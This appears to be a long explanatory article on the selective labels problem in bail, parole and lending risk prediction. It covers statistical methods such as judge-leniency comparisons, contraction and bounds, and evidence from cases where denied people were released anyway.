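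*Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) identifies the binary outcome as the main formal difference from Heckman's wage problem. A released person either fails or does not, while wages can take many values, so Heckman's simple correction term does not carry over directly. His method also requires either assuming normality or having a variable in W that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome. Selection works differently too, because a woman decides for herself whether a job is worth taking, while a judge decides whether to release someone by forecasting the outcome that detention then hides. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that this is why overlap often fails with selective labels, since the cases that officials find easiest to refuse never enter the training data.

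Lenders see whether an applicant repays only if they make the loan. Estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid is called *reject inference*. If a lender approves applicants purely by a score, no unobservables affect its decisions, because the score uses only recorded facts, but overlap fails completely below the cutoff. Applicants add a second layer of selection when they turn down the terms they are offered, for private reasons that may bear on whether they would repay. An applicant whom one bank rejects may borrow from another, and a credit bureau may record whether he repays. Parole boards lack this source of data because a prisoner cannot apply to another board. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that retraining a model only on the cases it accepted can make its errors worse.

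Medicine has a related problem called *verification bias*, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Doctors often use a definitive procedure, such as a biopsy, to confirm a disease only in selected patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a quick test is positive for 80 of them and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors biopsy everyone who tests positive and one in ten of those who test negative. The biopsies find 82 people with the disease, 80 of whom tested positive, so the quick test appears to detect 98 percent of cases when it really detects 80 percent. If doctors chose the negative patients for biopsy at random, reweighting corrects the estimate by counting each of the two cases found among them as ten.

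If a parole board keeps a prisoner in prison, his conduct on parole never takes place. Medical diagnosis is different, because a patient's disease does not depend on whether anyone performs a biopsy, and doctors can often perform one later. Coma patients are a closer parallel to parole, because doctors' treatment decisions determine which patients go on to have an observable recovery. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to patients whose outcome nobody could observe.

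### Treating consistent refusals as labels

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed inferring the missing labels from the refusals. They assume that experts who consistently make the same decision about a type of case are probably right about it. A first model predicts the decision D from X, which is possible because the files record D for everyone. The method then selects the cases whose predicted chance of release is below a small threshold, such as 5 percent, and labels each with the outcome that a refusal implies, which in bail would be failure. A second model is trained on these labels and the real outcomes of people who were released.

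They tried this on records from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. An outcome is missing if the call worker decided not to send the case for investigation, which here implies that the child is safe. On the real data, the added labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few cases that workers were almost certain to turn down. The method did much better on an altered version of the data, in which the researchers had set the outcomes so that the workers' confident refusals were always correct. The test shows that the method works when its central assumption holds, but not how often it holds.

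One official's habits can look like agreement among experts. If a single night-shift worker handles every call of a certain type, her decisions will be predictable even if her colleagues would disagree with them. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) therefore calculated how much each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted for slightly more, and set aside cases whose predictions depended too heavily on one person or a few.

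This safeguard does not help when all the experts share the same error. In the 2021 paper, the researchers used vital signs from a real emergency department and simulated 20 staff members deciding which patients needed priority care. A model trained only on whether patients went into hospital had an AUC of about 0.80 for identifying those who needed priority. Adding labels from consistent decisions raised it to 0.86 when the staff were reliable about older patients and patients in pain. When every staff member turned away every woman, the AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.602. Less uniform prejudice did little damage. The AUC was 0.816 when half the staff turned away all women, and 0.807 when the whole staff wrongly turned away 80 percent of the women who needed priority. These simulations had no missing outcomes, so the damage came only from the labels based on staff decisions.

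A parole board may be unanimous for reasons unrelated to risk. Suppose a board always refuses 100 elderly prisoners because of notorious murders, and 3 of them would fail if released. The method would record 100 failures, and the new score would rate such prisoners as dangerous. The evidence would then appear to support the board's refusals. This is a practical worry, because in many of the New York denials that Heller and colleagues read, the commissioners cited only the original crime. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova saw some benefit in capturing other concerns, because call workers care about more than the one outcome in the data. But a parole score built this way would mix the board's views on punishment into a number meant to measure risk.

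It is impossible to tell from the data whether decision-makers agree because of expertise or a shared mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend relying on knowledge of the setting and checking whether the added labels greatly change how often the model selects people from different groups. In their simulation, the change was largest when all the staff turned away all women. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses disagreements between officials instead of their agreement.

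### Selective labels and faulty outcome measures

Recorded outcomes can measure the wrong thing even when none are missing. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish the outcome that decision-makers care about, Y*, from the recorded stand-in for it, Y. For a parole board, Y* might be a new crime and Y a new arrest. Y is missing for people who stay in prison, which is the selective labels problem, and measurement error makes Y differ from Y* for people who are released.

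Both errors can affect the same records. Suppose the 10 and 50 percent in the earlier example of 1,000 prisoners with identical files are chances of committing a crime, and police make an arrest after two crimes in three. The board's 500 releases lead to 90 people committing crimes and 60 arrests, so the recorded failure rate is 12 percent. If police solved every crime, the rate would rise to 18 percent, but it would still leave out the prisoners who were denied release. If the board released all 1,000 and police still made arrests after two crimes in three, there would be 200 arrests, or 20 percent. The recorded rate would match the true rate of 30 percent only if the board released everyone and police solved every crime.

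The two errors can also cancel by accident. If police arrested all 90 released prisoners who committed crimes and also 60 who did not, the recorded rate would be 150 out of 500, or 30 percent. That matches the true average for all 1,000, but 60 of the 150 recorded failures would be people who had committed no crime.

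## Estimating the missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient judges

Judges in the same courthouse can differ widely in how many defendants they release. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, a strict judge and a lenient judge see similar defendants, including similar numbers of people whose risk does not show in the file. For many of the people the strict judge jails, the lenient judge will then have released someone similar, whose outcome is on record.

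*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* treats the judge as an *instrumental variable*, something that shifts a decision but has no other connection with the outcome. For this to work, judges must release different shares of people with the same recorded facts, the assignment of cases must be unrelated to the defendants' risk, and a judge must affect the recorded outcome only by releasing or detaining. Assigning cases by lottery meets the second condition even if the researcher doesn't know what the judges noticed at the hearing, whereas that unrecorded information can bias estimates made by reweighting.

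### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed *contraction*, a simple way to use these differences. It compares an algorithm with a strict judge at that judge's release rate, using only people whom a lenient judge released.

Suppose two judges each hear 100 cases that reached them by chance. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 fail, and the strict judge releases 60, of whom 10 fail. Comparing 18 with 10 reveals nothing about skill, since anyone who jails more people will see fewer failures. Contraction makes the numbers of releases equal:

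1. Start with the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. All their outcomes are known.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's risk score.
3. Remove the 30 with the highest scores, as if the algorithm had jailed them. This leaves 60, the number the strict judge released.
4. Count the failures that remain. The 30 people removed include 11 of the 18 who failed, so 7 are left.

The algorithm has 7 failures, compared with the strict judge's 10. The count uses only observed outcomes, because the algorithm jails everyone the lenient judge jailed, plus some of the people that judge released.

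If each judge heard 100 cases, a gap of three could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviation of the difference between two such counts is about 3.8. If each had heard 10,000 cases with the same rates, the gap would be 300 and the standard deviation about 38.

Even with more cases, this comparison would not test the algorithm on its own. The lenient judge had already jailed ten people, perhaps after noticing something at the hearing, so the 7 failures come from a joint rule that jails everyone the lenient judge would jail and then the highest scorers among the rest. An algorithm working alone would release the 60 lowest scorers out of all 100. Suppose these include five of the ten people the judge jailed and 55 of the people he released, and that 6 of those 55 failed. The algorithm's total would then be anywhere from 6 to 11, depending on how many of the other five would have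 failed, so it could do worse than the strict judge.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* makes the general point that such evaluations report only one of the failure rates that the data allow. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data* describes contraction as heuristic. The difficulty is smaller when the algorithm and the lenient judge mostly agree about whom to jail, because fewer of the people the algorithm would release then have missing outcomes.

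### The New York City bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm on a large set of New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. The algorithm used gradient boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of those before it. Its inputs were facts that judges also have at the bail hearing. For this comparison, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges and the judges' differences in leniency.

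In their policy simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to return to court. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that this is the risk New York City judges have to predict.

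These gains are simulated, and nobody was released or jailed because of them. An algorithm that re-ranks all defendants will also release some whom judges had jailed, so the simulation needs outcomes that were never observed. Contraction can supply them only up to the release rate of the most lenient judges. The comparison may also suffer from omitted payoff bias, since judges may have jailed some defendants with low predicted risk for reasons other than flight.

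### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

To estimate how many of the people in jail would have failed if released, researchers look at how failure rates change from strict judges to lenient ones and extend the trend. Contraction does not provide this estimate.

In a separate example, four groups of judges in one court release 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of defendants, and 10, 12, 14 and 16 percent of those released fail. The failure rate rises two points for every ten-point rise in the release rate, so extending the trend to full release gives a failure rate of 18 percent. A judge who released everyone would have no missing outcomes, so 18 percent is the estimated average risk of all defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, call this imaginary judge "supremely lenient".

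The risk of the jailed defendants can be found by subtraction. The most lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 14.4 of those 90 fail. If 18 of the 100 would fail with everyone released, then 3.6 of the ten in jail would have failed, or 36 percent. The same calculation works for every group of judges.

| Share released | Failure rate of the released | Failures per 100 cases | Detained who would have failed | Detained who would not have failed |
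|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 12.0 | 28.0 |
| 70% | 12% | 8.4 | 9.6 | 20.4 |
| 80% | 14% | 11.2 | 6.8 | 13.2 |
| 90% | 16% | 14.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |

If these judges detain people only because of risk, the last column is an estimate of their mistaken denials. The strictest judges would then have made 28 mistaken denials in every 100 cases. The method gives only totals, so it cannot identify which 28 of the 40 people in jail would have stayed out of trouble.

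Without assuming a straight line, we can still use the most lenient judges' records to bound the average risk between 14.4 percent (if none of the people they detained would have failed) and 24.4 percent (if all of them would have). The straight line gives one estimate within that range. If the ten people in every hundred whom these judges detained were unusually dangerous and 60 percent of them would have failed, the average would be 20.4 percent.

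A trend across judges can also reflect differences in skill. Suppose the judges who release 60 percent of defendants choose at random. The people they release would then fail at 18 percent, the same rate as defendants in general. A line from that point through the most lenient judges, whose released defendants fail at 16 percent, slopes downward and reaches about 15.3 percent at full release. This would imply that the people the lenient judges jail have a risk of only 9 percent, lower than the people they release. Arnold and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting the line locally, which gives most weight to judges near full release. They compare the method to a regression discontinuity design, in which researchers estimate what happens at a cutoff from the observations close to it.

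### Race and release in New York City

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull developed extrapolation to measure racial discrimination, which they define as a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who have the same value of Y(release). The raw gap in release rates cannot measure this, because the groups may differ in risk.

"Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions" uses 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 bail judges from November 2008 to November 2013. It estimates by extrapolation that 34.6 percent of white defendants and 43.6 percent of Black defendants would fail if all of them were released. Failing means missing court or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends.

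*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates to unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A further model of the judges' choices pointed to both racial bias, which covers prejudice and mistaken beliefs about a group's risk, and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as a signal of risk. The outcome includes arrests, so if police arrested Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in estimated risk would come from policing, and the two-thirds figure could be too low.

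The 2021 paper applies the same idea to an algorithm like the one in the Kleinberg study. The researchers trained it on released defendants, gave it no information about race, and set its threshold so that it recommended release for 73 percent of defendants, the same rate as the city's judges. Measuring discrimination then required extrapolating two numbers for each group. One was the group's average risk. The other was the share of the group whom the algorithm would release and who would fail, which came to 22.6 percent of white defendants and 21.3 percent of Black defendants.

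The algorithm would release about 65 percent of the white defendants who would fail (22.6 divided by 34.6) and about 49 percent of the Black defendants who would fail (21.3 divided by 43.6). Averaged over people who would fail and people who would not, the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same outcome was 7.9 percentage points, about three-quarters of the raw gap of 10.4 points. A simpler regression-based score, modelled on a widely used pretrial tool, produced a gap of 6.7 points.

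The gap was statistically distinguishable from zero only among people who would fail. Among people who would not fail, the algorithm also favoured white defendants, but chance could explain the difference. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the algorithm was lenient toward risky white defendants than that it mistakenly denied release to Black defendants more often.

Arnold and colleagues also calculated the gap from released defendants alone, as a researcher who ignored selective labels would. The result was only 1.2 points lower. Missing outcomes had little effect on this measure in a city that releases nearly three-quarters of defendants, but they could have a larger effect where officials release far fewer people.

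In a later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used judge assignment to change the algorithm itself. They traced the discrimination to inputs that differ systematically between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. For example, a prior arrest might be more common in one group even among people who would not commit misconduct if released. They measured these differences and removed them from the inputs. The new algorithms eliminated the measured discrimination and also predicted more accurately, because the method corrects for the missing outcomes of detained defendants.

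### Judges who mispredict risk

If a judge jails someone with a low score and releases someone with a high one, she may be making a mistake or she may know something that isn't in the file. The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a way to tell, in some cases, which is true. He estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

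If a judge predicts risk accurately, using whatever private knowledge she has, and detains everyone above some threshold of risk, then the average risk of the people she releases cannot be above that threshold, and the average risk of the people she detains cannot be below it. This holds for every kind of defendant to whom she applies the same threshold.

Suppose a strict judge releases 60 percent of defendants charged with theft, and 10 percent of those fail. A lenient colleague releases 95 percent of similar defendants, and 12 percent of those fail. Even if everyone the colleague jailed would have failed, only 16.4 percent of theft defendants would fail if all were released. The strict judge's releases account for 6 failures per 100 defendants, so at most 10.4 of the 40 she jails would have failed, or 26 percent. Now suppose that 40 percent of the drug defendants she releases fail. They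 are riskier on average than the theft defendants she jails, so she cannot be both predicting risk accurately and applying a single threshold, even if she has information about defendants that the data does not include.

A judge whose choices look inconsistent may think a missed court date matters less in a drug case than in a theft case. She would then have two thresholds, and her choices may be consistent with them. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance which characteristics to allow to affect how much a judge cares about a failure. The test also misses judges whose errors are too small to exceed the bounds, so the result is a minimum.

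Rambachan and Ludwig call the task enormously difficult for anyone, even judges with long experience, because people handle probabilities badly. They do not see the difficulty as a special failing of judges.

### Ranges when judges know more than the data

Several methods use fewer assumptions and produce a range. In *Robust Design and Evaluation*, the researcher sets limits on how far the failure rate of detained people could differ from that of released people with the same recorded facts. Those limits produce a range for each person's risk and for an algorithm's error rates. Random assignment of judges can supply the limits. Each judge's record confines the average risk of a group of defendants to a range, and the true average must lie within all of these ranges. In the example with four groups of judges, the strictest judges' record gives a range of 6 to 46 percent, and the most lenient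 judges' record gives 14.4 to 24.4 percent. This calculation requires no trend line or assumption about judges' skill.

Researchers first applied the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. Different assumptions about the missing outcomes substantially changed which applicants counted as low risk. Among approved loans, the benchmark credit score looked more accurate for people with higher incomes. The researchers calculated how much applicants with missing outcomes would have to differ from those with observed outcomes for that gap to vanish, so that a reader who knows lending can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

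*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data* asks when judge assignment can fix the risk exactly. It derives a formula which, for two judges and people with identical files, reduces to

average risk = difference in failures per 100 cases / difference in releases per 100 cases

For the strictest and most lenient judges in the example, this gives (14.4 − 6) / (90 − 60), or 28 percent. But the lenient judges' records show that the average cannot exceed 24.4 percent, so the formula is wrong here. It is right only if the effect of a change of judge on a person's chance of release is unrelated to that person's risk. This condition fails when judges detain the most dangerous people first, as most courts would hope they do. The paper describes the conditions for an exact answer as overly strong and also derives ranges. Its learning procedure can use exact answers or ranges, and when it has only ranges,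 it looks for the classifier that performs best in the worst case.

*Sensitivity analysis*, which does not require judge assignment, shows how the answer changes as the analyst assumes larger hidden differences between released and denied prisoners. In the earlier example of 1,000 prisoners with identical files, half were released, and 18 percent of those failed. If the denied prisoners had twice the odds of failing, their rate would be about 31 percent and the average for everyone 24 percent. With three times the odds, the rates would be 40 and 29 percent. The true rates in that example were 42 and 30 percent, so an analyst who stopped at three times the odds would have just missed them.

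*Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Jung, Shroff and colleagues, 2020) applied a more elaborate version to 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large American city. Judges released 69 percent of defendants without bail, and 13 percent of all defendants missed a court date. The researchers tested rules that each release everyone below a certain predicted risk and require bail from the rest. They assumed that every defendant has an unrecorded trait that makes a judge more likely to demand bail and the defendant more likely to miss court. A Bayesian model estimated how strong these effects could be and gave a range of plausible results for each rule.

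The uncertainty bands were narrow for rules close to what judges already did and wide for rules that released nearly everyone or hardly anyone. Under the model, estimates that ignored hidden risk were too low for rules that released nearly everyone. Even so, some rules would have released more people without bail and reduced missed court dates.

To test the method, Jung and colleagues built artificial data in which they knew every outcome, and then hid most of the recorded facts. They kept only age in one version, age and gender in another, and age, gender and past missed court dates in a third. The method's bands covered the true results each time and were wider when more was hidden. An older method, which let the hidden factor double or triple the odds, often missed the true results, and its bands stayed about the same width however much was hidden. But the hidden facts in this test were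 ordinary recorded ones. A judge's impression of a defendant may work differently, and no one can measure the strength of its effect from the data alone. The new method infers that strength from the structure of its model, which assumes that hidden factors have similar effects on people with similar predicted risks.

Liu and colleagues (2026), in their work on algorithmic frontiers, extend the use of ranges from single algorithms to all possible algorithms. An algorithm lies on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no other algorithm with the same inputs can make fewer errors for one group, or narrow the gap between the groups, without doing worse on another of these measures. Missing outcomes make both the current algorithm's position and the frontier uncertain. A researcher cannot assume that the detained are dangerous when judging the current algorithm and harmless when judging the alternatives,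 so Liu and colleagues apply each possible pattern of missing outcomes to all the algorithms at once. If no pattern puts the current algorithm on the frontier, a better one exists regardless of what the detained would have done if released.

This could matter in court because, under American employment discrimination law, a selection procedure that disadvantages one group can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. However, wide ranges will often leave it unclear whether such an alternative exists. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its empirical applications are still in preparation.

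### Random assignment and a common ranking

Steging and Zbiegień observe that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions nobody can verify. Comparing strict and lenient judges avoids the assumption that the file contains everything relevant, but it requires assumptions about how courts and judges work. Researchers can partly check some of these.

In New York City, Arnold and colleagues treat the assignment of judges as random only among cases in the same court at the same time, because the mix of defendants varies by court and shift. A researcher can test this assumption by comparing the ages, charges and records of the defendants who came before each judge. Similarity on these measures is some evidence of random assignment, but it does not prove that the defendants were also similar in ways the data don't capture. If lawyers with promising clients could delay a hearing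 until a lenient judge was sitting, the lenient judge's defendants would be less risky than their recorded characteristics indicated, and the line would underestimate the average risk.

The comparison also works only if judges release people on the same terms. Some judges may attach supervision or other conditions that make people more likely to return to court. If lenient judges do this more often, their low failure rates are partly due to the conditions, and the estimate doesn't describe what would happen if everyone were released on ordinary terms.

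Many studies of judges also assume that all judges rank defendants in the same order of risk and differ only in how much risk they accept. A lenient judge would then release everyone a strict judge releases. *Robust Design and Evaluation* describes this assumption as particularly unlikely to hold for comparisons between human decision-makers. For example, one judge may worry about drug cases and another about domestic violence.

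The assumption matters most when a researcher studies the extra people whom lenient judges release. In the example, moving from the strictest judges to the most lenient adds 30 releases and 8.4 failures per 100 cases, which suggests that those 30 people fail at 28 percent. But the lenient judges might release 40 people whom the strict ones would jail, and jail ten whom the strict ones would release. If none of those ten would fail, the 40 fail at only 21 percent. Contraction does not need a common ranking to compare its joint rule with a strict judge, because random assignment is enough. The ranges that come from each judge's record do not need one either.

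### The most lenient judge's release rate

Comparing judges provides no direct evidence about people whom every judge would jail. This group can be small in bail cases, but it still limits what the New York simulation can establish. If judges jail 27 percent of defendants, cutting the jailing rate by 41.9 percent means jailing about 16 percent and releasing 84 percent. Contraction can test such a policy only with judges who already release at least that share.

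In parole the limit is severe, because boards such as New York's have often refused most candidates. Suppose the most lenient panel of commissioners releases 30 percent of candidates, and 12 percent of those released fail. The average risk of all candidates then lies between 3.6 and 73.6 percent, a range seven times as wide as for the bail judges who release 90 percent. A trend line would still give a single estimate, but it would have to extend 70 percentage points beyond the highest observed release rate. If the true slope over that stretch differed from the estimated slope by a tenth of a point per point of release, the estimate would be off by seven points, compared with one point for the bail judges.

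Panels make the comparison harder still, because a strict commissioner and a lenient one may sit together and produce a middling release rate. The method relies on differences in release rates, which are likely to be smaller between panels than between commissioners deciding alone.

Contraction can only remove people from the most lenient panel's releases. If that panel released 30 percent of candidates, contraction could test whether a risk score would choose a safer 20 percent. It could not test the effect of releasing half, because that would mean freeing many people whom even that panel had refused.

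## What happened when people refused release got out

People whom every official would refuse to release sometimes get out anyway, because a court orders it, their sentence ends or an emergency forces prisons to make room. Their later behavior is the most direct evidence available about mistaken denials. It doesn't fully show how they would have behaved if the board had released them, because they leave later than the date the board considered and often under different conditions.

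### The patients moved after *Baxstrom v. Herold*

In 1958 police in Rochester, New York, arrested Johnnie Baxstrom for assault, and he received a prison sentence of up to three years. Officials declared him mentally ill in 1961 and moved him to Dannemora, a mental hospital for convicted felons. When his sentence expired that December, the state kept him there because its psychiatrists thought him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. He wrote his own petition for release, and in February 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Baxstrom v. Herold* that New York had denied him equal protection of the law by not letting him put his case to a jury, as other people facing commitment could. A jury then found that he did not need to stay in hospital. He left in May and died of epileptic seizures the next month.

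The ruling also covered hundreds of other patients, and from March 1966 New York moved 967 people from Dannemora and Matteawan, its two hospitals for the "criminally insane", to 18 civil hospitals, whose staff were afraid of them. The court ruled on procedural grounds, regardless of how dangerous each patient was, so nobody picked out the safest for transfer. In *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973), Steadman, a sociologist at the state's own Department of Mental Hygiene, reported what happened to them over the next four and a half years. He used the hospital and arrest records of 199 of the men, chosen at random, and all 47 of the women.

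In the first four years, 20 percent of the patients had a record of assault, in hospital or outside. In October 1970, half were still in civil hospitals, about a third were living in the community, and 14 percent had died. Only 26 of the 967 went back to a secure hospital. In the sample, 121 patients spent time in the community, for an average of 28.5 months. Police arrested 21 of them (17 percent), and courts convicted nine on a total of 17 counts. Three of the counts were felonies: grand larceny, possession of a dangerous weapon and robbery.

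The psychiatrists had predicted that these patients were too dangerous for a civil hospital, but the records contain no assaults by four in five of them. Only about half ever went to live in the community, so whether the rest would have been safe there was never tested. Civil hospital staff decided who went home and could have kept the riskiest patients, but Steadman found that patients with an assault on record went home almost as often as the others. Having someone outside who still took an interest in them made more difference to whether they went home. That support may also have made the patients who left safer than those who had nobody.

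For comparison, Steadman looked up 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer from the same two hospitals in the two years before the ruling.

| | Moved because of the ruling | Moved with psychiatrists' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 967 | 359 |
| Average age of the men | 48 | 58 |
| Assault on record | 20% | 6% |
| Spent time in the community | 49% | 36% |
| Arrested, among those who did | 17% | 12% |

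The approved patients did better, so the psychiatrists' ranking had some value. Much of that value may have come from age and criminal record, since the approved men were ten years older on average and the approved group had less serious criminal histories. The psychiatrists' larger error was holding back too many people.

Age and criminal record together also separated the violent patients from the others fairly well. Among 98 patients who went into the community, 14 were violent towards someone, and 11 of those 14 came from a group of 36 who were under 50 and had the more serious records. Detaining all 36 would have prevented most of the violence, but 25 of them would have been detained unnecessarily. Predicting that none of the 98 would be violent produces 14 errors, while predicting that exactly those 36 would be violent produces 28. The rule may do even worse on other patients, because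 its cutoffs were chosen using the same patients it was tested on.

Steadman warned that the Baxstrom patients were not typical of the people then entering hospitals for the criminally insane. They were middle-aged and had already spent an average of 14 years in such hospitals. The men in his next study, felony defendants whom courts had found unfit for trial, had an average age of 30. The low rates of violence among the Baxstrom patients therefore show that the state was holding many people who were harmless after a long confinement, but are much weaker evidence about how dangerous the same people were when first confined.

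### When courts overruled the experts

The best-known evidence that experts could predict violence came from a centre for dangerous offenders at Bridgewater, Massachusetts, where most of the patients were convicted sex offenders. A team led by Kozol recommended 386 patients for release, and 8 percent of them later committed a violent offence. Courts also released 49 patients whom the team considered dangerous, and 34.7 percent of them did. Kozol's team concluded that dangerousness "can reliably be diagnosed".

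Steadman, in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*, rejected that conclusion because the two groups had not been free for the same length of time. In the recommended group, 82 patients had spent an average of 43 months in treatment before release, so they had only 5 to 11 months outside before the follow-up ended. In the other group, 18 treated patients had 18 to 24 months outside. The published figures did not include how long everyone else had been free.

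Unequal time outside could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. If violent offences occurred at the same constant monthly rate in both groups, the 49 would have needed about five times as long outside to produce the gap. The midpoints of the two known ranges, 8 and 21 months, differ by a factor of about 2.6. The Bridgewater team therefore probably had some ability to identify riskier patients. But about 32 of the 49 had no violent offence on record, so the team made nearly two false alarms for every correct prediction.

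A New York law that took effect in 1971 required two psychiatrists to tell the court whether a felony defendant who was unfit for trial was dangerous. This made it possible to test predictions that a defendant was dangerous as well as predictions that he was not. Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza followed both groups for three years. Police arrested 13 of the 96 "dangerous" defendants who reached the community for a violent crime, or 14 percent, and 11 of the 70 "nondangerous" ones, or 16 percent. The rates for arrests of any kind were 49 and 54 percent. During their first stay in hospital, 42 percent of the dangerous group and 36 percent of the other group assaulted someone, a difference that chance could easily produce.

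Steadman's conclusion that the predictions "were not accurate at all" is a little too strong for groups this small. The margin of error on the difference in violent arrests is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate for the group judged dangerous could have been anywhere from 13 points lower to 9 points higher than for the other group. The defendants had also spent time in hospital before release, and treatment or a longer stay may have reduced the risk of those the psychiatrists correctly identified. But the results rule out anything like the skill that the law assumed.

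### Sex offenders whom Washington State did not commit

In 1990, Washington became the first American state to pass a civil commitment law for violent sex offenders. The law allows the state to confine a person indefinitely if a civil court finds him to be a "sexually violent predator". Officials refer candidates, but prosecutors do not always file a petition. When they do not, a person whom officials thought dangerous enough to refer may go free.

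The Washington State Institute for Public Policy has followed these people several times. Its *Sexually Violent Predators and Civil Commitment* (1998) covered 61 adults from the law's first six years. Two later reports followed larger groups for six years each. *Six-Year Follow-Up of Released Sex Offenders Recommended for Commitment* (2003) covered 89 people, and its successor, *Six-Year Follow-Up of 135 Released Sex Offenders Recommended for Commitment*, covered 135. According to Reutter's *Washington Study Finds Higher Recidivist Rate Amongst Sex Offenders* (2008), the last report concluded that the people referred had "a much higher pattern of recidivism than the full population of sex offenders".

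So the referrals, like the Bridgewater diagnoses, contained real information about risk. But a rate much higher than average can still be well below half. Suppose 4 percent of all sex offenders commit another sexual offence within six years, and the rate among those referred is five times as high, or 20 percent. Detaining 100 referred people would then mean wrongly denying release to 80 of them.

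The outcomes of people whom courts did commit are missing here, and they may be worse. Prosecutors presumably filed petitions in the cases they thought strongest, so the people they passed over were probably less dangerous on average. But a follow-up of people who left prison in the 1990s may overstate the risk of an older group today. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy has described more recent research that found a general decline in rates of sexual violence and less sexual reoffending at advanced ages.

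### Releases during the pandemic

The CARES Act of March 2020 allowed the US Federal Bureau of Prisons to send prisoners home to serve more of their sentences there. The Bureau sent home 13,204 people in just over three years. By May 2023, 521 of them (about 4 percent) were back in secure custody, 296 of those because of drug or alcohol use, according to the Niskanen Center's *Safer, Smarter, and Cheaper*. *CARES Act Home Confinement* (2023), a policy brief from the office of Senator Cory Booker, a supporter of the programme, reports from the Bureau's data that 22 people, or 0.17 percent, had been arrested for a new offence.

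The figures 521 and 22 differ because they count different things. Neither is a rate over a fixed period, since someone who went home in April 2023 had only a few weeks to fail.

The Bureau's own researchers made a fairer comparison. They matched people who went home under the CARES Act with similar people who went home under the ordinary rules, which allow less time in home confinement. Their main measure of failure was a return to a federal facility or a new arrest, whichever came first (Federal Bureau of Prisons, *Research Bulletin*, 2024). During home confinement, 4.2 percent of the CARES group failed, compared with 1.3 percent of the others. At least some of that difference is probably because the CARES group had more time at home in which to break a rule. The CARES group did slightly better after leaving the Bureau's custody, when 3.7 percent failed, compared with 5.0 percent of the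 others, and 0.9 percent were arrested for violence, compared with 1.3 percent.

These results are encouraging about the people the Bureau chose, who had a low or minimum risk rating and a health vulnerability. They are a weak test of decisions to deny release, because the Bureau had not judged these people too dangerous to release and was trying to send the safest home first. Home confinement is also a form of custody, so people may have behaved differently than they would have on parole.

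After litigation pushed North Carolina into releasing prisoners, police arrested 566 people from a sample of 1,180, or 48 percent, and courts convicted 20 percent, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper contrasted this with the low federal figures, but the people in the federal group were mostly low-risk to begin with. To find out whether North Carolina's releases caused extra crime, a researcher would need the arrest rate of similar prisoners who left on their ordinary dates.

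### New York prisoners who left after the board refused them

None of the earlier cases concerns an ordinary parole board. The closest evidence comes from Laqueur and Copus, who studied the New York parole hearings of 2012 to 2015. They trained a model on 4,168 men to predict any arrest and any violent felony arrest within three years, using 91 recorded facts such as age, sentence, time served and past arrests. The model averages the predictions of several machine-learning methods, giving more weight to those that did best on men left out of the training. On released men, its AUC was 0.79 for any arrest and about 0.72 for violent felony arrests.

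When Laqueur and Copus applied the model to the men the board had refused, the predicted risks were similar to those of the men it had released. Either the board had paid little attention to risk, or it had information about the refused men that the model lacked. If the second explanation is right, the refused men should have worse outcomes after release than the model predicted.

To check the model's predictions for men refused release, the researchers took 6,784 men whom the parole board had refused and who later left prison at the end of their sentences, early enough to allow three years of follow-up. The predictions fitted these men well for arrests of any kind. For violent felonies, the model predicted that 9 percent would be arrested (about 610 men), but 11.7 percent were (about 790). The model was also somewhat worse at ranking these men by risk than the men on parole, with an AUC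 of 0.72 for any arrest and 0.68 for violence.

Commissioners may have noticed some signs of danger that the files do not record, which would explain the shortfall for violence. But the shortfall is modest, and about 88 percent of these men had no violent felony arrest in three years. If the board refused them because it expected violence, and the police arrested most of those who were violent, then most of the refusals were mistaken.

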